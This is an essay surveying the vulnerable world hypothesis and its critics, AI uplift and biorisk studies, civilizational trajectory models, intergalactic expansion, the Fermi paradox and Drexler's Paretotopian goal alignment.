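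Differential development is also no lasting solution where attackers have a permanent advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a large advantage in biology, since a pathogen copies itself while researchers look for a cure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Some protective work also helps attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of tools that find software flaws, which help both people who repair the flaws and people who exploit them.

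Defence can still be worthwhile. In computer security, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking whether and how AI will shift the balance is more useful than asking which side has the advantage. Defenders want to shift the balance in their favour either way.

### Changing motives

It might seem that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would halve the risk from easy weapons. Bostrom thinks it would cut the risk by only about 5% or 10%. The reasoning is easier to follow with some symbols. Let *N* be the number of destructive people it would take to devastate civilization with some new technology. Nobody knows *N*, so suppose it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over *k* orders of magnitude, which makes "between 1 and 10" as likely as "between 100 and 1,000". Suppose also that the actual number of destructive people is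 at the top of this range, so that devastation is certain if nobody intervenes. Halving their number then saves civilization only if *N* lies between half the actual number and all of it. The chance of that is

log₁₀(2) / *k* ≈ 0.3 / *k*

which is 10% for three orders of magnitude and 5% for six. The result depends on there being far more destructive people than most of the possible technologies would need. If the actual number were only ten times the smallest possible *N*, halving it would cut the risk by 30%.

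Motives matter more where only a few states can do the damage. "Safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Better motives are also unlikely to prevent "worse global warming". Bostrom guesses that half the world's people would take a damaging action to save perhaps 1% of their income. If people became twice as altruistic, and would do so only to save 2%, this would help only if the action saved them between 1% and 2%.

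### Policing and its price

The calculation about motives also implies that the police must be very effective. Stopping nine attackers in ten reduces their number by one order of magnitude, which removes a third of the risk when *k* is three and a sixth when *k* is six. Stopping 999 in 1,000 removes nearly all of the risk when *k* is three but only half when *k* is six.

Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", whose parts he deliberately gives Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone.

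Bostrom writes that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have this system for less than 1% of world GDP. That requires world GDP to be above $14,000 per person. At market exchange rates it was about $11,000 in 2019, so the system would have cost about 1.2%. At purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP was between $17,000 and $18,000 per person, and the system would have cost about 0.8%. The claim holds only on the second measure, which is less suitable for cameras and chips that countries buy on a world market. But the difference is small, and Bostrom was only supposing that the price might fall to $140, not estimating what the system would cost.

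### Global governance, and why not wait

Domestic policing can't restrain states. For "safe first strike", Bostrom wants an authority that could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and submit to inspections, or that could keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. Some type 1 cases would also require such an authority. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused out of respect for privacy.

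Bostrom doubts there would be time to build these powers if we waited until a black ball was in sight. The superpowers managed only limited disarmament, even though they feared nuclear war for decades and the world spent over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new scientific result within days of its publication. He suggests states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

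As Bostrom notes, countries did phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is some evidence against his view. But that problem developed slowly, and the damage from a type 1 technology might not.

### Whether destruction is getting easier

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that Bostrom never claims the world is vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he is more sceptical of people in technology who say that small groups can do more and more damage. He has not seen anyone present data showing that trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quotes Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do and found none. The theoretical lethality of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle came out about equally lethal per dollar.

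The best reply is that a black ball need not continue any trend. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. The bomb depended on physics that was only a few decades old, so his knowledge of explosives was a poor guide to whether it would work. No easy way to destroy the world has arisen in nature in billions of years, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because people who understand a subject can search deliberately for what chance would almost never find.

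The drawback of this defence, as Nielsen admits, is that one can't test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it covers every technology that people might ever invent. Nielsen also proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. The opposition is only rough because both hypotheses would be true if some technology was bound to kill a fifth of humanity but none was likely to end civilization.

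Researchers can at least test whether AI is making dangerous skills more common. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, half worked with the internet alone and half also had the leading language models of mid-2025. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, against 6.6% of the other group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even made success less likely.

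Many readers took this as a sign that hands-on skill is a strong barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some failures that looked like clumsiness began with that advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial therefore probably understates how much current models can help a beginner, but finding out by how much would require a new trial. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience for security. Harvard's Belfer Center judges that physical obstacles, such as the need for equipment and trained staff, still matter but are weakening.

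AI might also make the worst attacks worse. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* raises the possibility that AI could both help more people cause harm and increase the harm each can cause. On Bostrom's definition, a technology gets closer to type 1 as it becomes easier to use and as it becomes more destructive.

Forecasters expect the danger to increase somewhat. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the estimates are for 2028 and also depend on safeguards. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models epidemics started by lone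 attackers or very small groups. It estimates a yearly chance of 0.15% to 1.0%, depending on how much AI helps, and about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.

These are serious risks, but 15% of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people, or 12,000 times the death toll in the experts' question. Hanson doubted that destruction had been getting easier, and the studies support the view that AI could make it easier. They don't show that anything close to a black ball is coming.

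The danger may also be temporary. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts in which the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic is higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030, then falls. If these forecasts are right, temporary protection and a head start for defensive technology might be enough, and the case for permanent surveillance would be much weaker.

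### Collapse without a black ball

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilization could collapse even if no single technology would devastate it by default, because harmless inventions can add up to a fragile system. If a system needs all *n* of its components, and each has an independent chance *F* of failing in a given year, the chance that the system fails that year is 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ. With 100 components and a 1% failure rate, that is about 63%. Real systems have backups, but some backups share a hidden weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all got their pigment from the same factory.

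Manheim thinks competition makes this worse. A company that fails can lose no more than it has, but the damage may spread much further, so companies spend less on resilience than would be best for society. Moderate spending can even backfire, because when it makes failures rarer, everyone builds larger and more complicated systems before the next failure.

The argument holds only if several things go wrong together. Technological progress must keep making at least one critical system more efficient but less resilient, weaknesses must stay hard to find, and growth must not make people so rich that they can easily afford resilience. For a total collapse, failures must also spread or share a cause, and people must be unable to return to simpler methods. Manheim admits that engineers deliberately made computer networks robust, which suggests that they could do the same elsewhere. The pigment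 shortage showed that hidden dependence is real, but the car industry survived it. Fragility seems a plausible danger, but it is much harder to believe that it is inevitable.

If Manheim is even partly right, however, some of Bostrom's remedies would not help, because policing and kinder motives would not prevent a collapse that nobody intends. Global rules might prevent it, as they might prevent "worse global warming", and so might investment in resilience. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, which Sandberg wrote with Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, covers a related theme.

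### The danger in the remedy

Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing" about the downsides of surveillance and global governance, partly because they are already well known. Hanson objects that anyone who looks for new, extreme scenarios in which more governance would help should look just as hard for ones in which it would hurt. Otherwise, he argues, they will take only the steps on the deliberation ladder that lead toward more governance. He also doubts that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios well, citing the policy response to nanotechnology.

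Near the end of the paper, Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lives differently. He adds that if a bad ideology captured a world government, no rival country would be left to show that something better was possible. Even a system that states built for emergencies and left switched off would make oppression more likely. Under the hypothesis, the necessary global power could also belong to one dominant country that imposed its will on the rest.

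He offers two main replies. Designers could split control of the system between independent parties, so that nobody could use it alone and each saw only the information they needed. A careful project in calm times might also prevent a worse one that frightened governments would rush through in a crisis. Nielsen is more hopeful about the first idea and asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees for liberty and safety. Past systems mostly served the regimes that ran them, so there may be better designs that nobody has tried. But a guarantee has to hold against the people in charge for as long as the system exists, and neither writer shows how it could.

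A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, while the devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis need not be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of devastation from a black ball and a 10% chance that civilization would then fail to recover, which makes the existential risk 3%. By Bostrom's own Maxipok rule, a surveillance system that eliminated this danger would still be a mistake if it carried more than a 3% risk of permanent tyranny. People who care mainly about the deaths might accept a higher risk of tyranny, but they too would need an estimate of it, and the paper doesn't include one. Bostrom says he has not settled whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall.

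In practice, he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for some laboratory workers, closer tracking of key materials and stricter checks on buyers of biotechnology supplies. AI companies now do some monitoring of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for worrying biological research. The company blocked the conversations voluntarily, and Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that there are no legal guardrails behind such decisions. Narrow measures cover only some of the possible black balls, but they are worth having even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, and they carry far less risk of tyranny than making everyone wear a camera.

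## How far civilization could reach and what could change its path

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong, Sandberg, Hanson, Häggström and colleagues (2019) divide civilization's possible long-run paths into four types. On a status quo trajectory, life stays broadly recognizable into the distant future. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more disasters seriously harm civilization. On a technological transformation trajectory, technology puts civilization on a fundamentally different course, and on an astronomical trajectory, civilization expands beyond Earth. One history can belong to several types, since a new technology might lead to a disaster or to expansion into space. The researchers thought the status quo was unlikely to last, especially because Earth's astronomical surroundings will eventually change so much.

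They left the vertical axis of their curves unlabeled because people with different ethical views would want to plot different things. Someone who counts the suffering of farm animals might think the world's total welfare is already below zero. Leaving the axis unlabeled makes the scheme acceptable to almost everyone, but it also means nobody can use the scheme to calculate whether one change to the future is worth more than another.

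### Changing the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares ways of changing humanity's future by plotting its value over time. The height of the curve is the value humanity produces per year, and the area under it is the total value of the future. Ord considers four simple changes to the curve. An advancement brings everything forward by a fixed time, while a speed-up makes all later progress permanently faster. A gain raises the value of every future year by the same amount, and an enhancement raises it by the same proportion.

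Suppose, for illustration, that humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now (*v*₀), an average of 8 a year over its whole future (*v̄*), and 10 a year at the end (*v*ₑ). The table shows how much value each change adds if the length of the future (*T*) is one million or ten million years.

| Change | Value added | Example | *T* = 1 million years | *T* = 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by *d* years | (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d* | 1 year | 9 | 9 |
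| Speed-up by a factor *g* | (*v*ₑ − *v̄*) × (1 − 1/*g*) × *T* | 1% faster | 19,800 | 198,000 |
| Gain of *a* units a year | *a* × *T* | 0.01 units a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Enhancement by a factor *h* | (*h* − 1) × *v̄* × *T* | 1% better | 80,000 | 800,000 |

The advancement is worth so little because its only lasting effect is to replace one year at today's level with one year at the final level. Unlike the other three, it isn't worth more if the future is longer.

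The first two rows also assume that humanity ends on a fixed date, as it might if an asteroid were approaching. If humanity instead destroys itself with some future technology, faster progress also brings the end forward. The one-year advancement then lowers the value of the future by 1 unit, and the speed-up lowers it by about 79,000 over a million years. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that the general case for faster progress is weak until people know more about whether progress hastens extinction. He would prefer work that advances some kinds of progress relative to others, which is close to Bostrom's differential technological development.

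Reducing existential risk affects the expected value of the future in the same way as an enhancement. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers of the near future, raising that to 80.8% multiplies the expected value by 1.01, exactly as a 1% enhancement does. A one-year advancement in a million-year future is worth only about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, which Ord thinks is much easier to achieve.

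The formulas therefore give some support to the critics of Maxipok, who want to improve the futures in which humanity survives. But a change counts as an enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise, and most improvements would have happened eventually. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first to do so probably brought it forward rather than permanently changing the pace of history. Ord's best candidate for a true enhancement is an improvement in humanity's values shortly before they become locked in. Extinction, by contrast, clearly makes a permanent difference, since nobody can reverse it.

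All of this assumes that value can be added up over time, which rules out some ethical views, such as judging the future by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. If the total value at present is negative, as in Baum and colleagues' example, skipping a year is a benefit. If the average value over the whole future is negative, a longer future is worse.

### What physics allows

How high the curve could rise depends partly on how far people could spread. Sandberg explored this in *Grand Futures*, a book he was still writing when FHI closed. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to find the limits on what a civilization could do if it organized itself well and survived. Friends had persuaded him to drop the first third, about how to solve all the world's problems. Hear This Idea introduced the book as upcoming in 2023, a year before the institute closed.

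Sandberg pointed out in that conversation that prediction is difficult because people decide for themselves what to do. His answer was exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics would allow future engineers to build. Drexler had used the approach for nanotechnology. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) applied it to travel between galaxies, on the general assumptions that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and that they can automate any task they can perform.

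The plan begins on Mercury, with one square kilometre of solar panels. Machines use the power to mine the planet, turn the material into mirrors and collectors, and put these into orbit around the Sun. The collectors send back energy for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight arrives as usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential and the machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four.

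The collectors then power electromagnetic launchers, which fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local materials. Armstrong and Sandberg consider a machine this small reasonable because an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, grows into an oak. On arrival, the machine builds new collectors and sends probes to the stars of its galaxy.

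Stopping is the hard part, because a 30-gram machine travelling at half the speed of light needs a fission rocket of about 31 tonnes to slow down. The table compares the options and shows how long each launch would need the collectors' entire output.

| Method of stopping | Launch mass of one probe | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
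| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No main rocket, slowed by the expansion of space | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The times are based on sending two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, 99% of light speed, because hitting a tiny grain of dust at that speed would destroy a probe.

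With a 500-tonne machine in place of the 30-gram one, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years instead of six hours, which is still short on a galactic timescale. Dust is a more serious problem because the number of probes needed grows exponentially with its density. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that it would take about 31 of the fastest probes for one to reach the most distant galaxies. With ten times as much dangerous dust, the same formula gives more than 700 trillion. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design.

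Calculations like these can show that a project breaks no known law of physics and wouldn't need an absurd amount of energy, but not that the machines would still work after billions of years in space or that anyone would want to send them. Armstrong and Sandberg offer some motives. A single determined group could launch the probes, others might flee an oppressive government, and a government might settle distant galaxies first to stop them. These are good reasons to doubt that every member of every civilization would stay at home forever, but they are much weaker evidence of what most civilizations would do.

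Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a more cautious model by the astronomer David Kipping. He models expansion as a growing sphere without specifying the machinery behind it, because guesses about advanced behaviour tend to look wrong later, as the supposed canals on Mars did.

Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* attacks the wider ambition. *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* (Tushnet 2026), a favourable review, reports Becker's calculation that if energy use kept growing at today's rate, people would need the output of every star in the observable universe within 3,700 years. In that time, even a ship travelling at the speed of light would cover only 3,700 light years and would still be well inside the Milky Way. So growth at anything like the present rate has to stop fairly soon. But Armstrong and Sandberg's plan doesn't depend on such growth,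 and Becker's calculation doesn't count against a civilization that spreads slowly and then levels off. Tushnet also complains that humanity's main problems are social and that talk of the far future distracts from them. That objection is about priorities and would apply even if the probes worked.

### What cosmic expansion puts out of reach

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a light signal sent today will take longer and longer to get from one galaxy to the next. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that such a signal can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. He calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, more than Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, partly because they counted only bright ones. We can see much further, to 46.4 billion light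 years, so more than 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are already beyond our reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same limit and adds that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image lie beyond it.

Speed makes a large difference, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the affectable universe. Coasting also reduces reach, since the expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that isn't under power. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes could therefore get only about 4 billion light years. A ship that kept up half the speed of light, perhaps by stopping to refuel, could get just over 8 billion and reach about eight times as many galaxies.

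Delay does little to reduce how much of the universe civilization could reach. About three galaxies slip out of reach every year, or around one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume. Waiting a million years would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion would put 20% out of reach. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would be left. Ord concludes that there is little cause to rush, since even a minute improvement in the chance of success would make up for a year's delay. The volume would take about 50 million years to shrink by 1%. If shrinking reach were the only loss from waiting, a one-point improvement in the chance of survival would justify a delay of at least that length, five times the figure in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*.

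Ord's distances depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion never stops accelerating. In 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a large galaxy survey, reported signs that the dark energy behind this acceleration may be weakening. If so, the distances would have to be recalculated, and more of the universe might stay within reach.

### Whether anyone else is there

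Other civilizations may already have claimed some of these galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation and found that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Yet nobody has seen any sign of such probes, which makes the Fermi paradox harder to explain.

The expectation of company usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way:

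*N* = stars formed per year × fraction with planets × habitable planets per system × fraction of those with life × fraction of those with intelligence × fraction of those that are detectable × years for which they stay detectable

People usually estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying single best guesses for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows with a toy example how misleading this can be. Suppose nine factors determine the chance that a star has a civilization, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the probability of finding none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

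If one instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, so an empty sky would be mildly surprising at most. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for most of that average. In half of the draws, the expected number is below about nine.

Sandberg and colleagues replaced the single guesses in the Drake equation with ranges. Astronomers know the rate of star formation fairly well, but nobody knows how easily life begins. It might need a chemical accident so improbable that it happened only once in the observable universe. They gave the rate at which life arises a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average result is 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. The resulting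 chance that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

Those figures don't account for any observations of the sky. A failed search of 1,000 stars raises each by only one percentage point. They rise to 99.6% and 85% if one assumes that any long-lived civilization would have settled the galaxy and that we would have noticed. These higher figures are only as strong as those two assumptions, and exploratory engineering can support only the first, by showing that settlement is possible.

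The result also weakens a gloomy argument about our own future. If civilizations often arise but none is visible, something may destroy nearly all of them before they can spread, and humanity should expect the same. Sandberg and colleagues examined how much the silence should lower our estimate of each factor. Depending on the kind of evidence, the median estimate of how often life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by at most a factor of two. Nearly all of the change falls on the origin of life because it was by far the most uncertain factor. A silent sky is therefore good evidence that life is rare but very weak evidence that we are doomed. This holds as long as the uncertainty about the steps that led to us covers more than about seven orders of magnitude and the chance of a civilization being detectable is not extremely uncertain.

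The bell curve for the origin of life is the easiest part to criticize, because it rests on the three researchers' own judgment. They defend its width by arguing that the rate at which life begins could depend exponentially on how large a molecule has to form by chance. Life's early start on Earth does little to narrow the range, because observers could only find themselves on a planet where life had begun. The width matters a great deal to the result for the observable universe. By a rough calculation with the other inputs unchanged, cutting the standard deviation from 50 orders of magnitude to five would lower the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to about 1%, and the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to about 30%.

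Sandberg and colleagues also drew each factor at random from other scientists' published estimates instead of using their own judgment. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel have raised a different difficulty, that the argument about humanity's future can change if the factors are correlated. Sandberg and colleagues checked two sources of correlation, gamma-ray bursts that sterilize whole regions and life spreading between planets, and found modest effects. So an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise anyone, but the figure for an empty universe is much less secure.

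If there are other civilizations, the affectable universe is not all ours to settle. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilization would imply some limit on our own expansion, because the two would eventually meet at a border. Extinction on Earth would also waste less if another civilization could put the same galaxies to good use.

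### Sharing the proceeds

People on Earth could fight over who gets the new resources long before anyone meets aliens. In a talk at FHI called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that enormous growth should make them less inclined to fight. The name combines "utopia" with the economist's term for a change that leaves nobody worse off. When there is vastly more to go round, each party can get nearly everything it wants from a share, and would risk losing that share by fighting for the whole.

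Suppose two equal powers have 1 unit of resources each and value every tenfold increase equally (logarithmic utility). The total then grows a millionfold. An equal split would give each side 1 million units, or six tenfold steps. A side that seized everything except its rival's original unit would have just under 2 million, or 6.3 steps. Winning would add only 5% to the benefit of sharing and losing would forfeit all of it, so fighting makes sense only for a side that is more than 95% sure of winning, even if the war does no damage. If the total had only doubled, the threshold would be 63%.

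The split needn't be equal, either. A power with only 1% of the new total would have 20,000 units, or 4.3 steps, which is over 70% of the benefit it would get from half. A strong party and a weak one therefore have plenty of room for a deal.

The argument depends heavily on logarithmic utility, which seems about right for food, houses and medical care. But a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible has a use for every galaxy, and values the second million units of resources as much as the first. Such a person would find a fight worthwhile at anything better than even odds, however large the growth. So the people most interested in astronomical resources may be the hardest to satisfy with a share of them.

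Rank causes the same problem, because if two governments care only about which of them is ahead, a millionfold increase in resources gives them nothing new to divide. Power is more complicated, because a government that doesn't care about rank for its own sake may still fear that a richer rival will attack later. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the same fear among civilizations that have no use for distant galaxies but take them anyway so that nobody else can use them as a base.

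Drexler's 2019 FHI report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a large collection of services for particular tasks, including design and engineering, rather than as a single agent with its own aims. He has continued to develop the idea since FHI closed in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, where he suggests that the same productive power could help rivals build strong defences and check that each other's weapons really are defensive. If that worked, governments could accept a smaller share without endangering themselves, though those that simply want to be first would still have a reason to compete.
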